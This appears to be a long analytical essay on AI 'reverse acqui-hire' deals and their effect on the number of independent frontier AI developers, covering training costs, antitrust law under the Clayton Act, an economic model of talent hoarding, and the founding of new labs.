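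Poolside's founders presented the deal as a way to keep a small group of companies from controlling artificial general intelligence. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support free, adaptable models. They encourage more organisations to run AI themselves, and many of those organisations will need Nvidia's chips, as Asianet Newsable points out in *Nvidia Reportedly Strikes $7B Licensing And Investment Deal With AI Startup Poolside*. The two aims are compatible for now, but the founders have given the world's leading chip supplier most of the team that might have built an independent alternative. If Nvidia later finds open models less useful to its business, what remains of Poolside will be in a weak position to replace them.

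Kant, Warner and the chief operating officer, Margarida Garcia, stayed at Poolside to pursue their own research projects. Their new $1 billion is half of what they needed for the cluster they lost at the end of 2025. Poolside kept working after that loss but concluded that it would have too little computing power to compete with frontier models in 2027.

The deal therefore probably removed no frontier developer. Poolside trained its own models, and its founders were free to decide what to do with them, but they said only that they could have built a rival to the frontier models with a bigger cluster. Of all the deals so far, this one may even be the most likely to increase the number of frontier developers. If Nemotron 4 comes close to the best models of its day, Nvidia, which has had no frontier model of its own, would become a frontier developer, partly with Poolside's team, and compete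 directly with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Specialists, product makers and suppliers

Most of the other targets were not developing frontier models. Covariant, for example, trained foundation models that taught robots to handle objects in warehouses. Amazon made a deal with it in August 2024, and *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, also in The Batch, compares the terms with Adept's. According to rokosbas' newsletter *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*, Amazon paid $380 million and hired all three founders and a quarter of the staff. One of the founders, Pieter Abbeel, joined Adept's Luan in announcing the AGI SF Lab, which drew leaders from both startups. Covariant's models can't sensibly be ranked against a chatbot, so its loss matters for robotics but does not change the number of frontier developers.

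Decart, an Israeli-founded startup that Amazon agreed to absorb in November 2026, also trained specialised models. Lucy edits live video, and Oasis generates interactive virtual worlds. According to NDTV Profit's *Amazon to Pay About $7.5 Billion For Decart AI Assets*, Amazon wanted Decart's software tools for getting more work out of AI chips and is not buying the models. Decart's founders, researchers and engineers will move to Amazon, which leaves few people to improve Lucy or Oasis.

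The Decart agreement is a borderline case. Wrobel's *Amazon to buy Israeli startup Decart for a reported $7.5 billion* reports that Amazon is acquiring the optimisation technology itself, whereas the buyers in the earlier deals took licences, and that the deal needs regulatory approval to close. Amazon has also tried to keep Decart's people. Israel National News' *Amazon announces $7.5 billion deal for Israeli AI technology* reports, citing the financial newspaper Calcalist, that the founders promised to stay for five years and that Amazon will pay in instalments. Amazon may have learned from Luan's early departure, though such terms are also common in ordinary acquisitions.

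Other targets sold products or tools, including Contextual AI, Dreamer and Windsurf, which made tools for programmers. After Google hired Windsurf's chief executive in 2025, the employees left behind risked being left with worthless shares until Cognition, another coding startup, rescued them, according to ff.co's *AI Acquihires*, an investor's blog. Huxe was even smaller. Its founders had helped create NotebookLM, Google's tool for turning documents into summaries and podcasts, before Apple obtained the right to hire them in 2026. Appleosophy reported that the deal was Apple's fourth disclosed AI deal of the year and became public through a database kept under the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

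The remaining targets supplied AI developers with data, training environments or hardware. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. FastAIJobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map* (2026) gives the price as $14.8 billion, but this figure should be treated with caution because the same list says Microsoft took only about 70% of Inflection's staff, when almost the whole team moved. Meta's large stake was unusual and made the deal closer to a minority investment than to a licence, although Scale AI still lost its chief executive to the buyer, as in the licensing deals.

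Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and grading systems that developers use to train and test AI agents. In early August 2026, Google was discussing a non-exclusive licence to its technology for about $1.5 billion and planned to hire some of the startup's specialists, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The figure came from unnamed people familiar with the talks. The deal's completion is unconfirmed, so it counts as a proposal for now.

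Nvidia made licensing-and-hiring deals with two hardware startups before it turned to Poolside. In 2025 it spent more than $900 million to license Enfabrica's technology and hire its chief executive and other employees. That December it paid Groq $20 billion for a licence to its chip designs and hired the founders and most of the staff. Groq appointed new leaders, and in August 2026 investors including Nvidia funded it at a valuation of $3.5 billion. That is about a sixth of what Nvidia had paid for the licence and the people, though Groq's business may have changed in the eight months between the two deals.

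### Effects outside the count

A deal with a supplier does not immediately change the number of frontier developers, but it can still hurt some of them. Suppose a lab has been buying training data from Scale AI. Its orders reveal a good deal about its plans, because a lab that suddenly wants thousands of expert answers in chemistry is presumably trying to make its next model better at chemistry. Once Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, the lab has to decide whether confidentiality rules are enough protection, and a cautious lab may switch suppliers even if Scale AI keeps every secret.

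If Google completes a non-exclusive deal with Mechanize, other developers can in principle still license Mechanize's existing training environments. But agents improve, and they learn little from environments they have already mastered, so customers need a steady supply of harder ones. The specialists who design those would be working for Google, so a licence to the existing ones would lose value, much as the models that Inflection and Adept kept did.

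The loss of independent suppliers hurts AI developers most in hardware. A developer that hopes to depend less on Nvidia needs other companies to design competitive chips, and Groq has lost most of its chip designers. Decart's software ran on processors from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, but its engineers will now concentrate on making Amazon's Trainium chips cheaper and easier to use. That could give developers a stronger alternative to Nvidia, but it also deprives them of a supplier that was not tied to any chipmaker.

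These effects matter less if customers can easily find or build a replacement. A developer with thousands of employees can set up its own data operation or write its own environments, but a small lab is more likely to rely on outside suppliers. Losing a good one might delay its next model long enough for it to fall out of the leading group. The number of frontier developers would then drop months after the deal, and the public record would not show that the two events were connected.

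The buyer may also get stronger. Meta was already training foundation models when it hired Wang, so any gains its models have made under him did not increase the number of developers. Google's coding agents had a weaker reputation than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Google looked for help first from Windsurf and then from Mechanize. If a trailing frontier developer catches up this way, competition among the leading developers becomes closer without a new entrant.

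### The deals and the number of developers

The table covers the deals discussed so far whose buyers and dates are known. "Near the frontier" refers to general ability at the time of the deal, a standard that Inflection narrowly met. The last column shows the change in the number of independent frontier developers by late 2026, with two values where the evidence about the target is too weak to choose between them.

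| Date | Buyer | Target | Trained foundation models? | Near the frontier? | Still trains them? | Effect on the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection | Yes | Yes, narrowly | Probably not | −1 |
| June 2024 | Amazon | Adept | Yes | Unproven | Almost certainly not | 0 or −1 |
| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | Yes | Unproven | No | 0 or −1 |
| August 2024 | Amazon | Covariant | Yes, for robots | No | Unclear | 0 |
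| June 2025 | Meta | Scale AI (49% stake) | No, supplied data | No | Not applicable | 0 |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf | Mainly a product company | No | Not applicable | 0 |
| 2025 | Nvidia | Enfabrica | No, made hardware | No | Not applicable | 0 |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | No, made chips | No | Not applicable | 0 |
| August 2026 | Nvidia | Poolside | Yes, for code | Probably not | Doubtful | 0 so far |
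| August 2026 (talks) | Google | Mechanize | No, made training environments | No | Not applicable | None confirmed |
| 2026 | Apple | Huxe | No, made an audio app | No | Not applicable | 0 |
| November 2026 (awaiting approval) | Amazon | Decart | Yes, for video and simulation | No | Doubtful | 0 |

On these figures, the deals removed between one and three independent frontier developers, all in the spring and summer of 2024. Only Inflection counts if a frontier developer must have good results on general tests. If several hundred million dollars, a strong research team and a working line of models put a company close enough to the frontier, Adept counts too. Character.AI, which had less money but more famous researchers, perhaps also counts under this second standard. That standard is generous, since it would also include labs that spent heavily and produced nothing remarkable.

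The counts of zero for Amazon and Nvidia are provisional. If Amazon's Nova models belong near the frontier, Amazon has become an additional developer. Adept's team would deserve only some of the credit, because when it arrived Amazon was already investing in an ambitious language model that it hoped would rival those of OpenAI and Google. Nvidia has not yet shown that it can build a model near the frontier with Poolside's software, the people who accept its 109 job offers and its own enormous supply of chips.

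## Whether the absorbed labs could have stayed at the frontier

The 2024 deals removed up to three frontier developers from the field only if Inflection, Adept and Character.AI would otherwise have kept training competitive models. Writers on the deals disagree about whether the three companies would have done so.

Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, portrays Inflection as a company on its way to success. It had wealthy backers, more than a million users, a plan to set itself apart from competitors and the people to carry it out. She thinks such a company could have coped with losing a founder, but Inflection lost nearly everyone at once. On this view, the large firms removed growing rivals from the market. Others see the same deals as an orderly exit for labs that could no longer pay for training. Adept and Character.AI both blamed the cost of building models,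 and the CMA found that Inflection was small and not gaining on its competitors.

Inflection's investors had probably lost faith in its prospects by March 2024. Hutchinson writes that they had once hoped it might be worth more than $1 trillion, and she cites an estimate that they got back 1.5 times their money from the first funding round and 1.1 times from the second. Investors who still hoped for $1 trillion would hardly have been content with a 10% gain. They may also have had no better choice, because the founders could leave without their consent. The estimate looks doubtful, because it implies payments of about $1.77 billion and Microsoft reportedly paid $650 million. The rest would have had to come from elsewhere, such as Inflection's unspent cash. Hutchinson and Fridman both write that Adept's backers also recovered their investment, but a licence fee of $25 million cannot explain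 that.

### The price of another model

A lab that rents its chips can estimate the cost of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run and the hourly price. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, has used rental prices in this way. Visual Capitalist's *Charted* reproduces the index's estimates for 2024, which include $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $107 million for xAI's Grok-2.

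The Meta figure is a cautious starting point. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low and high ends of these ranges give a total cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion, with a geometric midpoint of about $390 million, more than twice the cost of Meta's run.

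Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the rental cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.1. They studied models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they were released. Inflection-2 was one of them, so Inflection was training at frontier scale in 2023.

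More recent data show both faster and slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs are rising 3.5 times a year. This is consistent with its figures for computing power, which has grown fivefold each year for frontier models, and for chip performance per dollar, which has improved by about 49% a year. Together, these imply that costs grow roughly 3.4 times a year. But Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks the most expensive known training run in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds only a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. The real rise may be steeper, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*).

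The table projects the cost of one frontier run from $170 million in 2024 at each of these three rates.

| Growth per year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $170 million | $340 million | $680 million | $1.4 billion |
| 2.5 times | $170 million | $425 million | $1.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 3.5 times | $170 million | $595 million | $2.1 billion | $7.3 billion |

Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, enough for nine runs at the 2024 price. At the middle rate, the same sum would buy about one and a half runs in 2026 and a little over half a run in 2027. Adept's $414 million would have paid for two runs in 2024 and just under one in 2025. Character.AI's $193 million would have paid for one run in 2024 and less than half a run in 2025. Even if costs only doubled each year, neither Adept nor Character.AI could have paid for a 2026 run with the money it had raised.

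This comparison overstates what all three labs could afford. It counts all the money they had ever raised as still available, although they had been paying staff and renting chips since 2021 or 2022. It also compares that total with only one expense.

### The other bills

Staff are among the largest costs that the table omits. Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4, when equity was counted. A lab also has to acquire data and pay interest on any loans. If it buys its chips, it needs far more money at the start. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million by counting only the value the hardware lost during training, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. This helps explain why Poolside had to find $2 billion for a cluster when a single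 run would have cost much less.

A frontier developer also has to pay for experiments, failed attempts and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training runs for released models. If Adept had divided its money in the same way and spent nothing on salaries, it would have had $41 million for final runs over its whole life. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion that year on answering users' queries. This cost must have been a greater burden for Character.AI than for Adept, since Character.AI had a large audience and Adept had no public product.

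A cheaper final training run doesn't necessarily make a lab cheaper to operate. GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI expected its spending on research computing to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*.

A lab a little behind the leaders can skip some experiments because it can see which ideas worked for them. Denain and Wu examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. Adept had raised almost three times what MiniMax spent. MiniMax also put a larger share of its computing budget into final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of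 a follower, though Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train its own models. Adept could perhaps have lasted another two years as a follower, but a follower may never pass the frontier test.

This arithmetic allows for no new money, but frontier labs rarely rely only on what they have already raised. A case study of Anthropic by Campbell Hutcheson, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Investors and lenders were evidently willing to pay these bills for a lab with fast-growing sales. The absorbed labs' difficulty was persuading them that they would be the ones to earn the money back. Inflection had yet to earn money from its products, Adept had nothing on sale, and Character.AI's talks about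 a much larger round had ended without a deal.

Inflection could probably have trained at least one more competitive model after Inflection-2.5. Adept and Character.AI would have needed a large new investment within about a year even to attempt one.

### Labs that kept their teams

xAI, Mistral and Cohere were also young companies training their own models in 2024, and they kept their teams. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company announced two funding rounds of $6 billion each the following year. Together they came to about eight times what Inflection had raised in its life. xAI said it used ten times as many chips for Grok-3 as for Grok-2, and Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold but harmful incidents rise 56% in last year* suggests that the run may have cost $1 billion or more.

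Even that was not enough to keep xAI a separate company. It merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, took it over in February 2026. Epoch AI now calls it SpaceXAI and counts it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the leading developers whose use of computing power it tracks. Its Colossus 2 data centre has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips, more than any other known AI data centre. By late 2026 SpaceXAI was at the frontier in hardware, although a good model requires more than hardware. The takeover did not reduce the number of independent developers, because SpaceX had no frontier models of its own and belonged to no other AI developer.

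The French company Mistral trained its Mistral Large model in 2024 for $41 million, according to the AI Index, about a quarter of the figure for Meta's model. Mistral and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, both raised money in 2025 without having to merge or give up their researchers. Cohere announced a $500 million round in August, and Mistral announced €1.7 billion in new funding in September, led by ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

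Little suggests that Mistral or Cohere is at the frontier, however. Stanford HAI lists 20 organisations that produced notable models in 2025, with five models from xAI and none from Mistral or Cohere. The same report credits France and Canada with one notable model each, so the two companies cannot have contributed much. The count is a rough guide, since Epoch's staff choose the models by hand and consider citations and historical significance as well as performance. But neither company is among the leading developers whose computing power Epoch tracks. Mistral had raised much less than Inflection by the end of 2023 and still stayed in business, which shows that Inflection could have survived as a business too. It gives less reason to think that Inflection could have stayed at the frontier, which took xAI many times as much money.

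Looking only at surviving labs makes refusing a deal seem safer than it is. Suppose twelve labs turned down an offer in 2024, and by 2026 nine had closed or stopped training while three were still releasing models. A list of independent labs drawn up in 2026 would include the three but not the nine, and its readers might conclude that the absorbed labs could have lasted too, even though only a quarter of the labs that refused did. Labs that stop training tend to drop out of the rankings without any announcement. xAI is an especially poor guide to how the absorbed labs would have fared, because few founders can raise money the way Musk can.

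Comparing the absorbed labs with labs that failed could also understate the absorbed labs' prospects, since large firms presumably made offers to the best teams. A fair comparison would start with every company training large models in early 2024, record its money, users and results at that date, and follow all of them. With so few labs, the conclusion would still be very uncertain.

### Can a team be an asset?

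Even if Inflection, at least, might have lasted, a government would have needed legal grounds to stop the deal. The obvious candidate in the United States is section 7 of the Clayton Act, which the law firm Torys (2026) explains forbids a company to acquire the shares or "any part of the assets" of another if doing so may substantially lessen competition. The original act of 1914 covered only share purchases, and Congress added assets in 1950. Fridman reads this history as Congress repeatedly closing loopholes that companies had learned to use.

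David Wong's Comment for the Yale Law Journal, *An Acquisition by Another Name*, argues that if human capital is an economically significant asset, a firm that hires a startup's leaders and core engineers may have acquired assets under section 7 of the Clayton Act. His argument, summarised in National Law Review's *How AI talent deals are testing Clayton Act Section 7*, focuses on what was transferred and gives little weight to whether the startup still exists. Wong warns that if the law does not reach such deals, companies will increasingly use them to gather critical capabilities without a merger.

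His argument doesn't depend on the filing rules, since section 7 applies to acquisitions whether or not the parties had to report them. Fridman, who wants to change those rules, proposes that regulators consider the deal's value, how many people move, and whether the buyer continues the startup's former work. Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection meets all three criteria. Google's deal with Character.AI that year would meet the first, but it might not be covered by a rule that relied on staff numbers or continuity of work, because Google took only about a quarter of the staff and gave them different work.

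In March 2026 a senior antitrust staff member at the Federal Trade Commission said that these deals clearly transfer assets (Koenig, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, 2026). The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has been more cautious, asking when hiring a team amounts to acquiring assets (Mintz, *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, 2026).

Others doubt that a case would succeed. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* reports that Mr Quillian, a former FTC official, thinks section 7 would be hard to apply because often no assets or voting shares change hands and the licence is not exclusive. He thought the agencies' merger guidelines on eliminating potential entrants and on limiting rivals' access to key inputs fit better. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the effects of moving staff are too short-lived for section 7, since people can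 move again. But neither Adept nor Character.AI returned to the frontier when Luan and Shazeer left the jobs they took in these deals, so the effect on the number of developers has lasted longer than the jobs did.

Even if Wong's theory got a government into court, the government would still have to show that the deal may substantially lessen competition, and Inflection, with its tiny market share, would make a poor test case. The agencies' recent record also gives buyers little to fear. Snyder (2026), in *2023 Merger Guidelines and High Tech Merger Enforcement*, found that after the agencies issued tougher merger guidelines in 2023, they filed no section 7 case to block any of 41 transactions by five large technology firms.

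### What would have happened after a block

If a court had forbidden Google's agreement with Character.AI in August 2024, Google could not have taken the licence or paid the shareholders. Shazeer could still have resigned, because no court would have forced him to keep working for his own company. California, where Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were based, also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. If Google had then made separate offers to thirty researchers over the following year, it would have been hard to say at what point the hiring became an acquisition.

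A block would still have made the move slower and riskier. Without a waiver and a licence like those Microsoft obtained from Inflection, a buyer risks trade-secret claims and may hire fewer people. Wong's approach is therefore strongest against a coordinated deal in which the buyer pays for a licence, obtains a promise not to sue and recruits the whole team at once, and weakest against ordinary recruitment spread over months. Pittock argues in *Reverse Acquihires Reveal Antitrust's Need To Update Its Conceptual Understanding of Hiring* that antitrust law goes wrong here by treating hiring as a harmless agreement between a worker and an employer.

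A lab can fall behind the frontier long before it has lost all its staff. If a deal is blocked and the few people who know how to run the training cluster still leave one by one, the lab will struggle to train its next model and will have no licence fee to offset the loss. In that case, blocking the deal would leave the lab worse off than the deal did.

Experience with tougher merger enforcement also suggests that companies find substitutes for acquisitions. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025), in *No Exit*, point out that when the Biden administration sued to block more startup acquisitions, startups turned to licensing-and-hiring deals with buyers instead of listing on the stock market. The Federalist Society's *When Facts Bear Out Theory* describes an economic model that led to a similar prediction. In the model, which has an innovator, a dominant platform and a smaller rival platform,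 legal limits on acquisitions may lead the dominant platform to take over the innovation earlier, for instance by hiring the people behind it before they release a product. A ban on licensing-and-hiring deals might likewise push buyers towards recruiting key researchers while a lab is still small.

The lab might also close. Adept expected to spend much of its time raising money, and blocking its deal would not have provided any. Waiting for a decision can also harm a lab. Significant merger investigations last nearly a year on average, according to research cited by Hutchinson. At the middle rate in the table, a frontier run costs two and a half times as much by the end of such an investigation. Staff who know that a richer employer wants them also have little reason to begin a long project at a company that may not exist when the project ends.

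### Remedies that could keep a lab going

Hutchinson worries that these deals could undermine merger review, but she also thinks that the AI market has plenty of competition and innovation. She proposes contract terms for investors rather than blocking the deals. Investors could demand a larger guaranteed payout before other shareholders receive anything, or a share of the founders' future earnings. Both terms compensate investors for losing the team but don't help keep it together. They might discourage some deals by raising the price, but a buyer that can afford billions for a few dozen researchers may just pay more.

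Two of her other suggestions could affect whether a lab survives. One would give investors the right to veto any transaction that amounts to a sale in practice, although a veto would not stop people from resigning. The other would let investors start an auction when someone proposes a licensing-and-hiring deal, which might attract a buyer willing to keep the lab whole. If the highest bidder is another frontier developer, however, investors get a better price but the number of developers still falls.

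Fines do even less to maintain the number of independent developers. If regulators decided that Microsoft should have filed a notice before its deal with Inflection, they could seek a penalty, but Inflection would not get its engineers back. Cancelling the licence years later would have a similar result. Fridman notes that it is much harder to pull two companies apart than to stop them from combining, and that Congress introduced advance notice in 1976 for this reason. The problem is worse when the main asset is a group of people. According to Hutchinson, the FTC's inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals appear to have stalled. Even if the FTC had won a case over Adept, hardly anyone remained there to rebuild the lab.

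A remedy can preserve a developer only if it keeps enough researchers, computing power and money together under independent control before the team scatters. A regulator with advance notice could, for example, allow the licence only if the buyer hires no more than a few of the researchers and supplies the lab with computing power for its next two models. If the supply contract gave the buyer any say over what the lab trains or releases, the lab would fail the control test. Such terms might have suited Inflection, which already had a cluster and a recent model, if its staff wanted to stay. They would probably have done less for Adept, which had no product to fund another model after those two.

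A full takeover can sometimes preserve a developer better than a ban. SpaceX bought all of xAI, and the combined company kept training its own models with far more money than most startups could raise. A regulator concerned with the number of frontier developers would therefore have reason to welcome a rich buyer from outside AI, and to delay a licensing-and-hiring deal long enough for such a buyer to make an offer.

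## What the deals do to the founding of new labs

A researcher thinking of leaving Google to start a lab has reason to expect that a large firm may later pay to hire her. Google paid to rehire Character.AI's founders in 2024, three years after they left. The prospect of such a deal may lead people to found labs they otherwise wouldn't, but it may also make it harder to build a lab that lasts. A deal like Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team can therefore change the number of developers years later, by affecting which new labs are founded and whether they last.

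### A higher floor and a lower ceiling

Fortune (2025) reported in May that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was getting board control of her startup, Thinking Machines Lab, in a $2 billion funding round. Don Butler, managing director of Thomvest Ventures, suggested that investors might accept such terms because they figure that "Microsoft would do an acqui-hire for one or two billion, whatever's been raised".

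Investors who expect at least to get their money back can fund a lab with no product and a small chance of success. That expectation may be too optimistic. Character.AI's shareholders made a good profit, but Adept's reported licence fee was a small fraction of what its investors had put in. Founders can be more confident, because much of what the buyer spends goes to them as pay.

Other employees have less protection. Siegel Singh (2026) writes in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, that people who join a startup have usually received a share of the proceeds if someone buys it. In a licensing-and-hiring deal, investors and selected staff benefit first, and the employees who remain usually lose out. Their company may also lose customers. After Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, OpenAI and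 Scale's largest client, Google, ended their contracts with the company.

Anyone considering a job at a startup therefore has to judge both whether the business will succeed and whether the founders will leave early. Siegel Singh expects many of the best researchers to choose safer jobs at dominant firms. She also expects fewer future founders, because early employees often use money from one startup to start another, as PayPal's did in the 2000s, and employees who get nothing from a deal can't do that. Fortune (2025) reported similar unease in July 2025, after Google's $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf. Employees count on founders to look after as many of them as possible when a startup is sold, and the investor Daniel Dart of Rock Yard Ventures warned that startups as a whole would stop working without that trust.

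Startups can partly make up for this by paying higher salaries or promising every employee a share of any licence fee, but they then need more money from the beginning.

Siegel Singh also thinks the deals could reduce the supply of venture capital, which seems to contradict Butler. Venture funds rely on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures, and a lab that sells its team early won't become one of those successes. Both could be right, because a deal limits both an investor's losses and her gains. The possibility of a deal should make a lab more attractive to investors who think it will probably fail and less attractive to those who believe it is the next OpenAI.

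### Hiring a team to keep it from a rival

How often founders can expect an offer depends partly on why large firms make offers. In *Startup Acquisitions*, Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025) use a mathematical model to show that a firm may hire a team it cannot use well, just to keep it from a competitor. In their model, the firm buys the whole startup for its staff, but they note that hiring the staff directly, as Microsoft did with Inflection, can have similar effects.

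In the model, two equally strong firms compete in one market, and an entrepreneur runs a startup in an unrelated market, so neither firm would make a deal to remove a competitor. Each firm privately knows whether the startup's team would suit it well or badly, and each has the same probability, λ, of being a good match. One of them, the early firm, discovers the startup first and may make an offer. If no deal results, the late firm may make an offer, and then the game ends.

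In an invented example of how the firms choose, each firm earns 10 if nobody hires the team, and the startup earns 2 on its own. A firm that hires the team earns 14 if the match is good and 11 if it is poor, before paying for the startup. Its competitor's profit falls to 7 after a good match and to 9 after a poor one. The buyer has all the bargaining power, so it pays the entrepreneur only the 2 she would earn alone.

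The late firm doesn't need to worry about a competitor, since nobody can bid after it. With a good match, it makes 14 − 2 = 12 by hiring, more than the 10 it makes without hiring. With a poor match, hiring would make it only 9, so it doesn't hire.

An early firm with a good match also hires the team. With a poor match, it would make 9 by hiring. If it waits, it makes 7 if the late firm turns out to be a good match and 10 if not, or 10 − 3λ on average. Hiring is therefore at least as good as waiting once λ reaches one third. In general, a poorly matched early firm hires the team if

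λ ≥ (s + F − L) / (F − R),

where s is the startup's profit, F is each firm's profit if nobody hires the team, L is the profit of a poorly matched buyer before it pays the price, and R is the profit of a firm whose competitor has hired the team and matches it well. The top of the fraction is what the firm loses by hiring a team it can't use well. The bottom is the damage it would suffer if a well-matched competitor got the team.

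Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. In the example, the early firm and the startup together earn 12 when separate and 11 after the deal, so the deal makes the team less productive. The team would have been most productive at a well-matched late firm.

Consumers benefit when a buyer becomes more efficient but lose whatever the startup offered. In one example, their total benefit is 13 if the startup stays independent, 15 after a good match and 11 after a poor one. If good matches are unlikely, poorly matched firms don't hoard, and the few deals that occur help consumers. If good matches are very likely, most deals help them too. Deals harm consumers on average only when λ is between one third and one half, where hoarding is profitable and poor matches are still common. Banning all deals would help consumers in that range but harm them outside it, and a regulator can't easily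 find out what λ is. Benkert and colleagues leave open whether stricter review would do more good than harm.

### How well the model fits AI labs

The distinction between people and technology fits AI best. A firm that buys technology it can't use well can sell or license it to a competitor that can, but it can't sell its employees. Similarly, the non-exclusive licences in these deals leave the technology available to others, while the team works only for the buyer. The small number of potential buyers also fits, because hoarding is most likely in a market with few competitors, especially when a dominant firm faces a challenger. It disappears as the number of competitors becomes large.

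The model assumes an unrelated market, but Inflection's and Character.AI's models and chatbots competed with those of large firms. For such labs, this assumption leaves out a possible harm, the loss of a competitor.

One firm is also unlikely to have discovered these labs before the others. Benkert and colleagues had small, obscure startups in mind. They cite a Federal Trade Commission study of acquisitions by five large technology companies from 2010 to 2019, in which about 65% of the deals cost less than $25 million and more than half of the targets had fewer than ten employees. Every large AI company, by contrast, knew who Suleyman and Shazeer were. When both firms can bid at once, hoarding becomes less likely, and an entrepreneur with enough bargaining power can make it too expensive. Google also gave Shazeer a leading role on Gemini, which would be surprising if it had hired him only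 to keep him from a competitor.

The model starts with an existing startup, so it cannot show whether the prospect of a deal leads more people to found startups.

### More labs, fewer survivors

Suppose 20 researchers at large firms could each start a lab. Each lab would have a 20% chance of lasting as an independent developer, in which case the founder's share would be worth $100 million. Otherwise it would be worth nothing. Starting a lab is therefore worth $20 million to the founder on average. Ten of the researchers would earn $15 million by staying, so they leave to found labs. The other ten would earn $30 million by staying, so they stay. On average, two of the ten new labs last.

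Now large firms start to offer deals to 60% of labs, before anyone can tell which ones would have lasted. A deal pays the founder $50 million, so she accepts, since carrying on is worth only $20 million on average. The expected payoff from founding a lab rises to

0.6 × $50 million + 0.4 × $20 million = $38 million.

All 20 researchers now start labs. Twelve take a deal and eight continue without one. On average, 1.6 of those eight survive. Twice as many labs start as before, but fewer survive. The table shows how the result changes with the share of labs that receive an offer.

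| Share of labs offered a deal | Founder's expected payoff | Labs founded | Labs that take a deal | Labs that last, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 40% | $32 million | 20 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 50% | $35 million | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 60% | $38 million | 20 | 12 | 1.6 |

If a fraction *a* of labs take a deal and the rest are as likely to last as before, the number of labs founded must grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *a*) for the number of lasting labs to rise. If 60% take a deal, more than 2.5 times as many labs would have to be founded as before.

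Buyers don't choose at random, though. If they mostly pick the teams that would have lasted, the loss is greater than in the table. But a founder who knows that her lab has a better than even chance of lasting would refuse $50 million, so some of the strongest labs would survive. If Siegel Singh's concern about employees proved right and the remaining labs had trouble recruiting, their chance of lasting might fall. A drop from 20% to 15% would leave 1.5 lasting labs in the 50% row, fewer than with no deals at all.

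### The new labs of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have been founding labs. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", startups that put long-term AI research before products. They had raised $23 billion over two years, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Radical Ventures, a venture firm, counts more than 40 over three years, with $40 billion raised. It invests in such labs, so it has an interest in presenting them as a success.

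Google has lost some of its most senior people to new labs. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le founded Discovery Loop in August 2026, and its $1.2 billion seed round included money from Google's parent, Alphabet (Dean, 2026, *Our Seed Round*). Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini with Shazeer. David Silver of Google DeepMind had already raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* that more of his former colleagues were seeking up to $700 million for Emulate. Yann LeCun left Meta and raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* reported that Mirendil's founders came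 from Anthropic.

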